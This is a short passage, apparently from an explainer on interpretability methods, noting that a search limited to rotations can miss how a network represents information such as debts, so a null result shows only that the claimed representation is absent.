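These restrictions can make a search miss information that the network represents. For example, a network might represent debts in a form that no rotation can reveal, and a search limited to rotations would then find nothing. The researchers could conclude only that the network does not represent debts in the way they had claimed, not that it ignores them.
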